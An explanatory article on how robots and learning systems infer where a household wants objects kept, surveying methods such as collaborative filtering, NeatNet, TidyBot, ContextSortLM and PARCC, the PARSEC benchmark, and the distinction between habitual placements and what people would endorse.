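# Learning where people want things kept, and what tidiness reveals about their values

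## What a machine must learn in order to tidy a room

Tidying a home means moving objects to the places where the people who live there want them. A robot needs physical skills for this, such as finding, grasping and carrying things without breaking them. It also needs to work out which objects are out of place and where each should go. Researchers in robotics and machine learning have mostly treated this second task as a prediction problem. They give a model examples of where people put things, then test whether it can predict where the same people, or similar people, would put something else.

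A tidying robot needs good predictions of where people put things, but those predictions may still not reflect what a person values. People put things down out of habit or in a hurry, and they sometimes disapprove of where their own belongings end up.

Ana and Ben share a flat with their child. On an ordinary evening, there is a mug on the floor by the sofa and a medicine box on the kitchen counter. A teapot that the family rarely uses takes up half a shelf near the stove, and a half-finished school project covers the table. A cleaner on a first visit would know roughly what to do with the mug, but would have to guess where the medicine box and the teapot belong. A sensible cleaner would leave the project alone, although it makes by far the most mess.

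### Why tidying has no ready-made goal

For some household tasks, a programmer can write the goal in one line. A robot sent to the kitchen, for example, has succeeded when it is there. In *Housekeep*, Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) introduced a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems, in which a simulated robot must tidy a house without being told which objects to move. They observe that specifying the goal of this task would require a rule for where every object can and cannot go. They collected 268 categories of object and counted 128 distinct combinations of a room and a kind of furniture or appliance, which suggests that the rules would have to cover 34,304 pairs, even without accounting for differences between households.

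A *receptacle* is a surface or container that can hold an object, such as a shelf, drawer or table, though Kant and colleagues use the word only for flat horizontal surfaces. An *arrangement* assigns every object to a place, such as each item in Ana and Ben's kitchen to its shelf. If a receptacle can hold any number of objects, n objects and m receptacles allow mⁿ arrangements. The houses in Housekeep have between 19 and 78 receptacles, and the researchers set out seven to ten objects in each test episode. Ten objects in a house with 19 receptacles allow 19¹⁰ arrangements, or about six trillion. Any resident would reject most of these at a glance, probably without being able to state the rule.

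The right place for an object depends on the object, the room, the person, and what is already there. A kitchen counter suits a fruit basket, as Kant and colleagues note, but a bathroom counter may not. One household keeps tinned food in a kitchen cabinet and another in the pantry. A mug usually belongs wherever the other mugs are, unless that shelf is full. A *placement preference* is a person's ranking of the possible places for an object, and the ranking may change as other objects move.

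To act on such preferences, a machine needs them in a form it can compute with. The usual form is a *reward function*, a rule that scores states of the world by how much a person wants them, according to the designer's assumptions. The simplest version for tidying would give each object points for its own place and add them up, but this cannot represent some simple preferences. Suppose Ana wants the mug and the teapot on the same shelf and does not mind whether it is the upper or the lower. Let the mug earn m₁ points on the upper shelf and m₂ on the lower, and the teapot t₁ and t₂. The two arrangements she likes score m₁ + t₁ and m₂ + t₂, and the two she dislikes score m₁ + t₂ and m₂ + t₁. Both pairs add up to m₁ + m₂ + t₁ + t₂, so the arrangements she likes cannot both outscore the ones she dislikes, whatever points the designer chooses. To capture her preference, the reward function has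 to include a term for which objects stand together, and the machine has to learn each such term as well.

A person can supply the goal directly. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) connected GPT Astra, an OpenAI model that takes in images as well as text, to a humanoid robot and let it explore an unfamiliar kitchen. The system built a three-dimensional model of the room from what the robot recorded. It then gathered the coffee bags on the kitchen island, threw away the spoiled cartons and, in a second demonstration, fetched medicine from a closed drawer, all without training data from that kitchen. The machine handled the navigation and planning, but the person who gave the instruction specified that the coffee bags belonged in the middle of the island. The practical reason for wanting a machine that can learn where things go is that people who had to tell it where to put every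 object each evening might prefer to tidy up themselves.

### Four questions about one medicine box

To ask where the medicine box belongs can mean several things, and different evidence bears on each.

Where a box of tablets belongs can mean where it usually is. A camera in the kitchen could find that place within a month. Ana's box is usually on the counter beside the kettle, because she takes a tablet with her morning tea. But usual places include those where people merely put things down. To separate these from the places where people put things when they tidy, Kant and colleagues showed 372 participants an object and a room, and had them sort the room's receptacles into those where the object is found before housekeeping, those where it is found after housekeeping, and those where it is unlikely to be at either time. A model that learns from pictures of ordinary homes has no such labels,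 and people rarely photograph their homes just after tidying them.

The question can also be where a person puts the box when tidying, and the evidence for that is their behaviour. When visitors are due in ten minutes, Ana sweeps the box into the drawer under the counter, the nearest closed space. Her choice reflects her lack of time as well as a preference.

In a third version, the machine must learn what Ana calls tidy. A *tidiness judgement* is a person's verdict on whether an object or room is in order, and it may differ from how that person lives. When shown photographs of the flat, Ana says that medicine goes in the bathroom cabinet and that the drawer is just where the box ends up. The Housekeep data are probably closer to such judgements than to records of behaviour, because the participants sorted receptacles on a screen rather than moving real objects.

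The same data show that one person's judgment of where an object belongs may be a poor guide to another's. Kant and colleagues collected ten responses for each pairing of object and room and kept the eight that agreed best. Even so, about 90% of what remained showed only fair to moderate agreement on Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that discounts the agreement expected by chance. People agreed more about sports equipment, tools and stationery, which tend to have specific places, and less about fruit, packaged food and medicines. Kant and colleagues regard the result as a high-quality record of what most people prefer. That may be right for a stapler, but the majority view on where a medicine box belongs is weak evidence of where Ana wants hers.

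Finally, the question can be about what Ana would endorse on reflection, after considering the relevant facts, reasons and alternatives. She has not noticed that her child can now reach the bathroom cabinet by standing on the edge of the bath, and she has not considered that steam can damage tablets. If she took both facts into account, she would want the box in the high kitchen cupboard that has a latch. She has never put it there, and she would not have named that cupboard if a researcher had asked. Evidence of what she would endorse is hard to get because she may never deliberate in this way, and philosophers disagree about what sort of deliberation should count.

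The box has four plausible places: the counter, the drawer, the bathroom cabinet and the latched cupboard. A robot that had learned perfectly from Ana's tidying would put it in the drawer, where the child can reach it, and a researcher who scored the robot against her past behaviour would count that as a success.

Most objects are less troublesome. The mug may be by the sofa in the evenings, but Ana puts it away with the other mugs, calls that tidy and would see no reason to change her mind. The teapot is harder to interpret. It may be near the stove because Ben is fond of it or because nobody has thought about it for years, and a machine cannot tell which from its position alone.

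### Order, reminders and work in progress

Well before anyone tried to teach a robot to tidy, the anthropologist Mary Douglas argued in *Purity and Danger* (1966) that there is no absolute dirt. On her account, dirt is whatever offends against an order people already have in mind, and cleaning is a positive effort to make the surroundings fit that order. Readers usually remember the argument by the phrase "matter out of place". Richard Fardon, writing on her work, allows that she may have borrowed the phrase, and *The Theory of Dirt* cites an 1853 speech by Lord Palmerston to the Royal Agricultural Society as its earliest known version.

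Douglas gives the example of a bathroom that someone had made by putting a door at each end of a back corridor in an old house. The corridor's contents were still there, including an engraved portrait, some books, gardening tools and a row of gumboots. The room was spotless, but Douglas, who thought herself rather tolerant of disorder, could not relax among objects that had made perfect sense in a corridor. A robot that looked for grime would have found nothing to do, and one that had learned where the gumboots usually stood would have left them there, so neither would have put her at ease. Douglas was mainly writing about order that a whole society shares, though, and two adults who share a flat may well have different ideas of where things belong.

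Thomas Malone's 1983 study, *How Do People Organize Their Desks?*, gives reasons for a machine to be slower to clear things away. Malone interviewed ten office workers about the papers in their offices and distinguished files, which are labelled and usually ordered, from piles, which may be neither. Deciding how to categorise a document is hard, and a pile lets its owner postpone the decision. A document in plain view also reminds its owner to act on it, which it no longer does inside a folder. Ten office workers are a small basis for conclusions about family homes, but a letter propped against the fruit bowl can serve as the same kind of reminder.

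In *The Intelligent Use of Space*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1995) treated space as a resource that people manage, much as they manage time and memory. He drew on videos of cooking, assembly and packing, everyday observation, and experiments with the computer game Tetris. In his classification, some arrangements simplify choice and others simplify perception. In a further group, people keep moving things as they work, which spares them mental computation.

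One cook whom Kirsh filmed sliced tomatoes, mushrooms and peppers for a salad and laid them out in separate rows. She wanted to spread them evenly around an unfamiliar oval platter without running out of tomatoes halfway. People judge length more reliably than area or volume, so the rows let her see at a glance how much of each vegetable was left. Three heaps would have looked about as tidy, but the amounts would have been harder to judge. Kirsh also describes leaving a roll of film by the front door as a reminder to take it when going out. Film isn't usually kept there, so a robot with a good model of where film is kept would return it to a drawer and remove the reminder.

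Another of his cases concerns reflection. Some dieters keep certain foods in the pantry rather than the fridge to avoid snacking on them. The inconvenience is deliberate, so a robot that moved food to wherever its owner most often looked for it would defeat the plan.

Kirsh was illustrating a classification, and he assumed that the people he studied were experts, or nearly so, at what they were doing. His examples do not establish how often an object left out in a home carries this sort of information. The mug by the sofa is probably there only because nobody took it back to the kitchen. The arrangement of the school project may well matter, though. If the child has laid out the pieces in the order they have to be glued, a robot could box them all without losing any and still undo an afternoon's work. A photograph of the table might not be enough to tell such a layout from a mess.

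### Home robots in late 2026

Humanoid robots now clean some homes, but mostly under human control and mostly doing chores that don't require knowing where things belong. The San Francisco startup Tau Robotics usually sends two robots per visit, each operated by a person at a central location with help from AI, according to Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, published in early December. In August, CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* listed the chores as vacuuming, cleaning kitchen counters and taking out the trash. Tau's cofounder told MIT Technology Review that the robots can vacuum and mop without human help, but that making beds and folding laundry require a pilot whose movements the robot copies. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Tests Humanoid Robot Cleaning Service in San Francisco* (2026)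 adds that the company had completed only a couple of hundred cleanings. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) reported in October that 1X's humanoid NEO, on sale for $20,000, also works under an operator, who wears a virtual-reality headset. Tesla has delayed customer deliveries of its Optimus robot until late 2027 because of problems with hands, durability and AI, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*. Tau prices its visits with data collection in mind. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) reports that the company keeps unblurred footage of the home indefinitely to train future models unless a customer asks for deletion. Such footage can show where a household's things were and where a remote operator put them, but not where the household would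 have put them.

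## Learning one person's placements from examples

Ana will never show a robot where everything in the flat goes, so any method for learning her placements has to generalize from a few examples. Researchers have supplemented such examples with other people's answers, networks trained on other people's rooms, the general knowledge in language models, and logic. The mistakes a method makes about Ana depend largely on which of these it adds to her own examples.

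### Pairs of objects and other people's answers

*Collaborative filtering* predicts a person's unknown preferences from those of people with similar known preferences. Online shops use it to recommend products. Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues applied it to tidying in *Robot, Organize my Shelves!* and extended the method in *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects* (2015). Their method relates people to pairs of objects, rather than to single products as a shop does. A rating of 1 means that a person wants the two objects in the same container, 0 means that the person wants them apart, and 0.5 means "maybe". The ratings therefore capture which objects belong together, which a reward function that scores each object separately cannot do.

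For groceries, Abdo and colleagues collected 37,597 ratings from 1,284 people through a crowdsourcing service. The ratings covered 179 pairs drawn from 22 kinds of item. Each person rated about 30 pairs, which left some 84% of the table of pairs and people empty. The method fills the gaps with this formula:

r̂ᵢⱼ = μ + bᵢ + bⱼ + sᵢ · tⱼ

Here r̂ᵢⱼ is the predicted rating of pair i by person j, and μ is the mean of all known ratings. The bias bᵢ is high for pairs that most people keep together, such as pepper and spices, and bⱼ is high for people who tend to answer yes. The last term captures taste. It multiplies two short lists of numbers, sᵢ and tⱼ, usually three each, entry by entry and adds up the results. The list tⱼ is a *preference vector*, which summarises how person j arranges things. Nobody specifies what the numbers stand for. The method searches for the biases and vectors that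 give the smallest squared error on the known ratings, with a small penalty on large values to discourage overfitting.

Suppose Clara keeps coffee, tea and sugar on one shelf and flour on another, while David keeps coffee and tea on one shelf and sugar and flour on another. Ana has put coffee and sugar together and flour elsewhere, and the robot has no record of where she keeps tea. One taste number for each person and each pair of items is enough for this example.

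| Pair | Clara | David | Ana | Pair bias bᵢ | Pair's taste number sᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee, tea | 1 | 1 | ? | 0.6 | 0 |
| coffee, sugar | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| coffee, flour | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| tea, sugar | 1 | 0 | ? | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| tea, flour | 0 | 0 | ? | −0.4 | 0 |
| sugar, flour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.5 |

The 15 known ratings average 0.4, so μ = 0.4. If Clara's taste number is 1, David's is −1 and neither has a personal bias, the values in the table reproduce all 12 of their ratings. For tea and sugar, for example, the formula gives 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 for Clara and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 for David. Ana's rating of coffee and flour fits only if her bias is 0, and her other two ratings then require a taste number of 1, the same as Clara's. The formula therefore predicts that Ana would rate coffee and tea 1, tea and sugar 1, and tea and flour 0. Averaging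 Clara's and David's ratings of tea and sugar would have given 0.5, which would not help decide where Ana's tea goes. In a real fit, the penalty would pull all these numbers slightly towards zero.

The robot still has to turn the predicted pair ratings into shelf assignments. The method treats the objects as points in a graph, uses the ratings as the strengths of the links between them, and looks for the division into groups that cuts the least total link strength. Finding the best division is computationally hard, so Abdo and colleagues approximated it with spectral clustering. This technique builds a matrix with each object's total link strength on the diagonal and the negated ratings everywhere else. The number of eigenvalues close to zero suggests the number of groups. In Ana's case the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3 and 3, which suggests two groups. The matching eigenvectors give each object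 coordinates, and objects with similar coordinates share a shelf, so the tea joins the coffee and sugar.

After 12 answers from a new person, the method predicted the exact rating for 64.6% of that person's remaining pairs, compared with 49.8% when using everyone else's average rating. Eight questions chosen to cover different kinds of pair worked about as well as 12 random ones. In each of 25 runs with a real robot, Abdo and colleagues filled the shelves with 15 items in one survey participant's style and had the robot put away two more. The robot chose the right shelf for 82% of these added items.

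If nobody has rated an object, its pairs have no taste number, so the method uses the category trees of online shops, where two products are similar if they share a narrow category. Suppose nobody has rated salt, and the tree gives salt and coffee a similarity of 0.3. If the tree also gives pepper and coffee 0.3, but Ana has rated that pair 0, the method applies the same correction to salt and coffee and lowers its prediction to 0. In a test with toys, this approach found the right box for a new toy 83% of the time, but it could not make a prediction for a torch, because the shop's tree did not relate it to any other toy. Among the groceries, it could not make predictions for bread and candy for the same reason.

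A different test by Abdo and colleagues bears more directly on what people value. They asked 16 people to rate all 55 pairs of 11 objects, so no ratings had to be predicted, and showed each person the arrangement that the clustering step produced. Only five accepted it unchanged, and on average people moved two objects. Their ratings of pairs were therefore an imperfect guide to the arrangements they would accept. The clustering step may partly explain this, but the ratings were also often inconsistent. A person may want pasta with rice and pasta with tomato sauce, but not rice with tomato sauce, and no arrangement satisfies all three wishes.

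The method also outputs groups of objects, not the places to keep them. It might learn that Ana's medicine box belongs with the plasters, but it cannot choose between the latched cupboard and the bathroom cabinet unless one of them already holds something that goes with the box.

### A style compressed into a few numbers

A robot can stock a pantry if it knows which items to group together, but to lay a table it needs to know where to put each object. Kapelyukh and Johns (2021), in *My House, My Rules*, built NeatNet, a neural network that outputs coordinates for each object. To collect data, they had 75 people spend about five minutes each in a browser-based simulator, arranging scenes such as a dining table, an office desk and rows of coloured shapes. They trained the network on arrangements from 67 of these people and tested it on the other eight.

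NeatNet is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses the positions of a person's objects into a few numbers, called the preference vector, and its decoder tries to rebuild the positions from them. The vector is too small to store every position, so the encoder learns to keep information that helps predict many positions at once, such as whether the person is left-handed.

The encoder takes in a scene as a graph, in which each object has a description and a position and is linked to every other object. Its graph layers update the numbers for each object with a weighted mix of the numbers for the others. The network learns the weights, so the plate can count for more than the salt when it processes the fork. The encoder then adds up the results and reduces them to the preference vector. If a person has arranged several scenes, it averages their vectors. The decoder takes this vector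 and a list of objects without positions, and it outputs a position for each object. Training minimises the following quantity:

‖predicted positions − actual positions‖² + β · KL

The word "variational" refers to the second term. During training, the encoder outputs a range of plausible vectors rather than a single one, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far that range departs from a standard bell curve. Penalising this departure keeps people's vectors close together, so the decoder is more likely to handle a newcomer whose vector falls between those of two people in the training data. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty. Kapelyukh and Johns used a smaller β for the realistic scenes than for the coloured shapes, so the arrangements could follow individual tastes more closely.

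NeatNet relies on an object's name when the object was not in the training data. It uses a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers and gives similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. Further layers extract the features that matter for tidying. NeatNet had no examples of a laptop, but it had each test user's placements of the computer, monitor, keyboard and mouse. The test users rated its laptop placements 9.2 out of 10 for tidiness. A simpler method, which placed the laptop beside the object with the most similar name, put it under the desk with the desktop computer and scored 1.7.

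Table settings show that a personal model is useful when people place the same object differently. NeatNet predicted the hidden position of a fork with an average error of 1.2 cm, compared with 15 cm for the mean position across all training users. This is probably because left-handed and right-handed people put the fork on opposite sides, so the mean falls where hardly anyone puts it. For the plate, the mean position was slightly more accurate than NeatNet's prediction, since almost everyone puts the plate in the same spot.

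Kapelyukh and Johns also had the network rebuild arrangements that the test users had already made, and the users sometimes preferred its version to their own. On average, they gave NeatNet 8.8 and their own arrangements 8.5, though with eight raters the difference may be chance. Kapelyukh and Johns suggest that people place objects imprecisely and that the network corrects the errors using what it learned from others. If they are right, people can find the network's prediction tidier than an exact copy of their own arrangement. But the network can't distinguish a careless placement from a deliberate but unusual one, so the correction that straightens a crooked knife could also put away the letter that Ana props against the fruit bowl as a reminder.

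The results for new scenes need more caution. NeatNet scored 9.7 when it used a person's arrangement of one set of coloured shapes to predict how they would arrange another set. However, people had to split the shapes into two lines, by either shape or colour, so the network mainly had to detect which of the two they chose. Kapelyukh and Johns did not test whether the way someone lays a table predicts how they arrange a desk. The network also takes in information only about objects, not furniture, so a model trained on one kitchen has no information about the cupboards in another.

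### Rules written by a language model

By 2023 researchers no longer needed to survey other people to learn where one person wanted things kept. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues) gave a language model a handful of that person's placements and had it summarise them as a general rule. The prompt was computer code, with a list of objects, a list of receptacles and a command for each example placement. It ended with the start of a comment, which the model completed with the summary. A second prompt contained the summary and some new objects, and the model filled in where each one should go.

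| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Examples from the person | yellow shirt → drawer; dark purple shirt → closet; white socks → drawer; black shirt → closet |
| Rule from the language model | light-coloured clothes in the drawer, dark-coloured clothes in the closet |
| Places for new objects | black socks → closet; white shirt → drawer; navy socks → closet; beige shirt → drawer |

The rule also helped the robot recognise objects. TidyBot extracted the categories from the rule and gave them to an image classifier, which had to distinguish only light clothes from dark ones instead of naming every garment. The classifier labelled 95.5% of images correctly when it used these categories, and 70.7% when it had to choose from the names of all the objects in the scene.

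Wu and colleagues wrote a benchmark of 96 scenarios, each with between four and ten example placements and the same number of new objects. TidyBot placed 91.2% of the new objects correctly. When the model went straight from examples to placements without writing a summary, accuracy fell to 78.5%. With no examples and only common sense to go on, it was 45.6%. With summaries written by people, accuracy rose to 97.5%. The language model was a variant of GPT-3, which is several generations old by late 2026, so current models may well close part of the gap between their summaries and those written by people.

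The real robot put away 85.0% of objects over 240 attempts. The overhead camera located 92.5% of the objects, the classifier correctly categorized 95.5% of those, and the robot completed the movement for 96.2%. These three rates multiply to 85.0%, so errors in these steps account for the whole shortfall. Given the category, the language model chose the right receptacle every time. The task was easier than tidying a real home in one important respect, because the researchers had given the robot the position of every receptacle.

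TidyBot's summaries went wrong in two typical ways. Some only listed the example objects, which gave no guidance about new ones. Others merged receptacles, so the top drawer and the bottom drawer became "drawers" and the robot had no way to choose between them.

Even a good summary goes beyond the evidence. The four examples in the table also fit a rule that puts dark shirts in the closet and everything else, including black socks, in the drawer. The language model presumably produced the light and dark rule because people more often sort clothes that way. This is a reasonable guess for most people, but the only socks in the examples are white, so nothing shows that this person sorts socks by colour as they do shirts. The benchmark favours such guesses because its scenarios follow sorting criteria such as category, material or function, so there is nearly always a simple rule to find.

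### Several acceptable places for one object

Real people are less consistent than the people in TidyBot's scenarios. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, asked 72 online workers to arrange six different sets of objects in the same place, such as a fridge, a pantry or a bathroom cabinet. One person's fridge arrangements resembled each other less than arrangements generated from written rules did. In one of the paper's examples, a user puts the peanut butter on different shelves at different times but prefers to have it beside the bread.

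A method that draws its rule from one arrangement, as TidyBot does, can overfit by treating incidental details as requirements. If the peanut butter was on the top shelf, the rule always puts it there. Summarising all the arrangements in one piece of text causes the opposite problem, because language models tend to simplify when they summarise. The text might say only that food goes on the shelves, which is true but useless. Ramachandruni and Chernova found this tendency in a version of APRICOT, another system based on a language model, that could not ask the user questions. It put too many objects on the same surfaces.

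Their method, ContextSortLM, works in three steps. A language model first writes separate rules for each past arrangement. In a second call, it merges them into a structured record that can keep conflicting rules by listing several acceptable places for each kind of object. The final prompt contains this record and lists the current contents of the shelves as placement commands, and the model adds commands for the new objects. For the peanut butter, the record might list the top shelf with the jam and the bottom-left shelf with the bread. If the bread is on the bottom left today, the peanut butter can go there.

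The record therefore limits what the method can learn from any single arrangement, and what is on the shelves now helps it choose among the options. An earlier method that learns only from past arrangements would put the peanut butter in its usual place even if someone had since filled that shelf with cleaning products. When Ramachandruni and Chernova compared the methods on arrangements by real users, ContextSortLM placed the largest share of objects correctly.

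It has trouble with crowded shelves, where it relies too heavily on the record and sometimes groups objects that don't belong together. Stray placements also cause errors. In Ramachandruni and Chernova's example, someone leaves a coffee mug in the fridge, and the fridge may then enter the record as another acceptable place for it. They hope to filter out such outliers.

Ana's medicine box would be harder to filter. If past arrangements show it on the counter three times and in the drawer twice, the record will probably list both. That accurately describes what Ana does, but she would call neither place tidy. The method cannot distinguish a person who is happy with either of two places from one who has never found a good place. Information about time might help. *EgoAsk* (2026) describes models that learn from sequences of an object's locations and from the user's actions. These could show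 that the box goes to the counter with the morning tea and to the drawer just before visitors arrive, but they would not show that Ana prefers the bathroom cabinet.

### Placements as logical statements

A shelf label cannot describe how objects on the same shelf are arranged relative to one another. The cook Kirsh filmed laid out her vegetables in rows so that she could see how much was left, but the label "on the counter" would fit a heap equally well. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (Cuellar, Siu and Shah, 2025) introduces PARCC, a logical language for such relations, and a way to infer statements in it from examples.

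PARCC treats objects as rectangles on a flat surface and sorts them into classes, such as apples and cans. It has two basic relations, each with a compass direction. Objects are "discrete" if they do not overlap, and "externally connected" if they touch without overlapping. Applied to whole classes, the relations have these definitions:

DR_N(A, B): every object in A is discrete from, and north of, every object in B.

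EC_N(A, B): every object in A touches, on the given side, at least one object in B.

Statements can combine these relations with "and", "or" and "not". For example, a rule might require every orange to touch another orange to the north or south, which would produce columns of oranges.

The program first lists the statements that hold in every demonstration, skipping any that follow from a simpler one already on the list. Many of these hold by accident, so the program then scatters the same objects at random and estimates how often each statement would hold by chance. Suppose there are eight demonstrations with three blue objects in each, and 90% of randomly placed blue objects satisfy some statement. The chance that all 24 would satisfy it is 0.9²⁴, or about 8%. This is above the 5% cutoff, so the program discards the statement. If only 30% of randomly placed blue objects touch another blue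 one, the chance that all 24 would is less than one in a trillion, so the program keeps the rule that blue objects touch. The calculation assumes that objects satisfy a rule independently of one another, which Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge is not always realistic.

They tested the method on 35 people with a simulated box-packing task. Each person studied eight layouts that followed 12 hidden rules and made eight more layouts in the same style. Participants then described the patterns in their own words and, after an introduction to PARCC, wrote them in the logical language. The table shows how often the hidden rules appeared in the inferred statements and in the two kinds of description.

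| Kind of rule | Inferred from layouts | Written in PARCC by the person | Described in ordinary words |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour lies north or east of another | 100% | 80–86% | 94% |
| Objects of one colour touch each other | 100% | 20% | 83% |
| Objects fit into corners | 88–91% | 6–9% | 63% |
| Objects stay inside the box | 74–88% | 0–3% | 3% |

The last row is the most useful for tidying. Almost nobody mentioned that the objects had to stay inside the box, presumably because it seemed too obvious, yet the program could recover the rule from most of the layouts. If people describe their homes in the same way, a robot that relies on instructions will miss whatever its owner takes for granted. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants, though, because they had only just learned the notation. Cuellar and colleagues also note that matching ordinary words to logical formulas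 involves some judgement. The study shows that people convey a rule better by following it than by stating it, but because the participants were copying patterns that researchers had designed, it does not show that their own habits at home follow rules.

PARCC keeps only the rules that hold in every demonstration, so a mug left in the fridge once would remove a rule, whereas in ContextSortLM it might add an acceptable place. The search also grows quickly with the number of classes. With three colours and the walls of the box, the program checked about 49,000 statements in four and a half seconds. When Cuellar and colleagues also allowed rules that join statements about different classes with "or", the program took about a minute and reached the same result for every participant. A kitchen has far more than three kinds of object. Many of them also stand on top of one another, which a language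 for flat rectangles cannot describe.

One advantage of shelf labels is that the names of places carry meaning. A language model can use the fact that one receptacle is a fridge and another is a cupboard with a latch. PARCC treats classes such as "blue" or "wall" as arbitrary labels, and would reach the same conclusions if they were "milk" and "fridge".

### Which method suits which home

The choice of method depends first on what data are available. If thousands of people have already rated the same objects, collaborative filtering needs only about a dozen answers from a new person. Abdo and colleagues could fit their model to a new person in 10 to 20 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop, so the household's data would not have to leave the home. NeatNet needs arrangements of the same scene by many people, so it suits a standard table setting better than a family's cupboards. PARCC needs no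 data from other people, but the demonstrations it learns from have to be consistent. For a household with a few examples and no survey data, a language model is probably the best starting point.

The language model's general knowledge still comes from other people, although no researcher had to survey them. When examples are scarce, the model fills the gaps with what people usually do. This works well for a household with common habits. But if Ben keeps his best teapot near the stove because he is fond of it, a few placements of other crockery are unlikely to reveal that. In *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, Collin and Ayub (2026) rely less on general knowledge. They train a small model for each person and room, and consult a language model only when the small one is uncertain.

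Some objects have much the same place in every home, so their places hardly need to be learned for each person, while others move around. *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026) draws this distinction for finding objects, but it also applies to putting them away. The paper's method gives more or less weight to the resident's traits depending on how fixed an object's place is. The contrast between plates and forks in NeatNet's results supports this approach.

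The methods that work from names, NeatNet and the two based on language models, handle new objects more easily than the others. Collaborative filtering can place a new object if a shop lists it in a suitable category, and PARCC can apply its rules once someone has assigned the object to an existing class. Names can mislead, however. A tin labelled "biscuits" may contain sewing thread, and none of these methods would check the contents.

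The evidence that these methods can apply a person's preferences to a new room is weaker than it first appears. ContextSortLM can arrange objects in a kind of furniture it was not trained on, but each person in Ramachandruni and Chernova's data arranged objects in only one place, so the room was new to the model but the person's earlier arrangements all came from it. TidyBot's scenarios likewise used the same receptacles for the examples and the new objects. If Ana and Ben moved to a flat without a top drawer, a rule that sends medicine to "the top drawer" would be of little use. Pair scores might transfer best because they do not include receptacles, but this is a conjecture.

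Output in the form of shelf labels suits storage, and coordinates suit a desk or table, although NeatNet's coordinates do not guarantee that an object will fit. *GOPLA* (2025) generates three-dimensional positions and accounts for collisions. PARCC's relations suit layouts in which order or contact matters. They might also suit the school project on the family's table, but the robot would not have the several examples it would need.

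Ana can also check some outputs more easily than others. If TidyBot produced a rule that medicine goes in the drawer, she could read it and cross it out, but she couldn't tell what to correct in a preference vector of three numbers. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) falls between the two, describing preferences with four plainly named constructs, such as habitual convenience and spatial practicality. Readable rules are a strong reason to prefer the language-model methods in a home, although the box-packing study suggests that people would correct a wrong rule more easily than they would notice a missing one.

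## Measuring how well a model predicts placements

Researchers test whether a model has learned where Ana keeps things by withholding one of her arrangements, showing the model the others, and having it predict the missing one. They compare the prediction with her actual arrangement. A computer can repeat this test thousands of times, but the meaning of the result depends on whose arrangements the researchers used and what they counted as a match.

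### Counting the errors

*Placement accuracy* is the share of objects that a model puts where the person put them in the withheld arrangement. *Scene edit distance* is the smallest number of objects that someone would have to move to turn the prediction into the person's arrangement. The number of *incorrectly grouped objects* is the smallest number that someone would have to move to group the objects as the person did, regardless of which shelf each group is on.

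Suppose Ana keeps coffee, tea and sugar on the upper shelf of a cupboard, and flour and rice on the lower one. Two models each fill the empty cupboard.

| | Upper shelf | Lower shelf | Placement accuracy | Scene edit distance | Incorrectly grouped objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | coffee, tea, sugar | flour, rice | – | – | – |
| Model A | flour, rice | coffee, tea, sugar | 0/5 = 0 | 5 | 0 |
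| Model B | coffee, tea | sugar, flour, rice | 4/5 = 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

Model A groups the items correctly but puts both groups on the wrong shelves, so it has no grouping errors but the worst possible accuracy. If Ana chose the shelves arbitrarily, she may well prefer Model A's cupboard to Model B's, because the sugar is still beside the coffee. If she keeps the flour low because the bag is heavy, she will probably prefer Model B's.

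Placement accuracy and scene edit distance give the same information. With n objects to place, the distance is n × (1 − accuracy), which for Model B is 5 × 0.2 = 1. The grouping count adds the most information when the shelves are nearly empty. If the coffee is already on the upper shelf, a model that puts the tea and sugar beside it has also chosen the right shelf, so the count adds less.

### The PARSEC benchmark

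In 2025, Ramachandruni and Chernova used these measures to compare most of the methods in the previous section. Their benchmark is called PARSEC (unrelated to the logical language PARCC). After excluding three people who failed attention checks, they had 432 arrangements, six from each of 72 online workers, using 93 categories of object. Each person worked with one of 15 environments, which were versions of a pantry, a bathroom cabinet, a bedroom dresser, a fridge and a display shelf.

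Ramachandruni and Chernova used each arrangement in turn as the target, with the same person's other five as the history. They removed some or all of the objects from the target, and the models had to put them back. Varying which objects were removed produced about 110,000 examples, but these all derive from the same 432 arrangements, so they provide less evidence than 110,000 independent examples would.

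The table gives placement accuracy for people whose arrangements the models had not seen in training. ConSOR is a neural network that relies only on the objects already in place. The extended version of collaborative filtering uses those objects as well as past arrangements.

| Method | Average | One column of identical shelves | Grid of identical shelves | Mixed surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
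| APRICOT, without questions | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| TidyBot variant | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| ConSOR | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Collaborative filtering | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| NeatNet | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Collaborative filtering, extended | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

ContextSortLM put about 59% of objects where the person had put them. If its errors were independent, it would place all five objects in a set of five correctly only about 7% of the time (0.59⁵).

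The top three methods use a language model and had no training on PARSEC data. All three ran on a mid-2023 version of GPT-4, so current models may do better. Collin and Ayub have since reached 0.61 with their hybrid method, though their own benchmark consists of synthetic users.

The low scores near the bottom are partly due to a shortage of data. NeatNet has to learn each environment separately, and 72 people across 15 environments leaves about five for each, whereas Kapelyukh and Johns had trained it on 67. Collaborative filtering is at a further disadvantage because it predicts which objects belong together, while placement accuracy depends on which shelf each object goes on.

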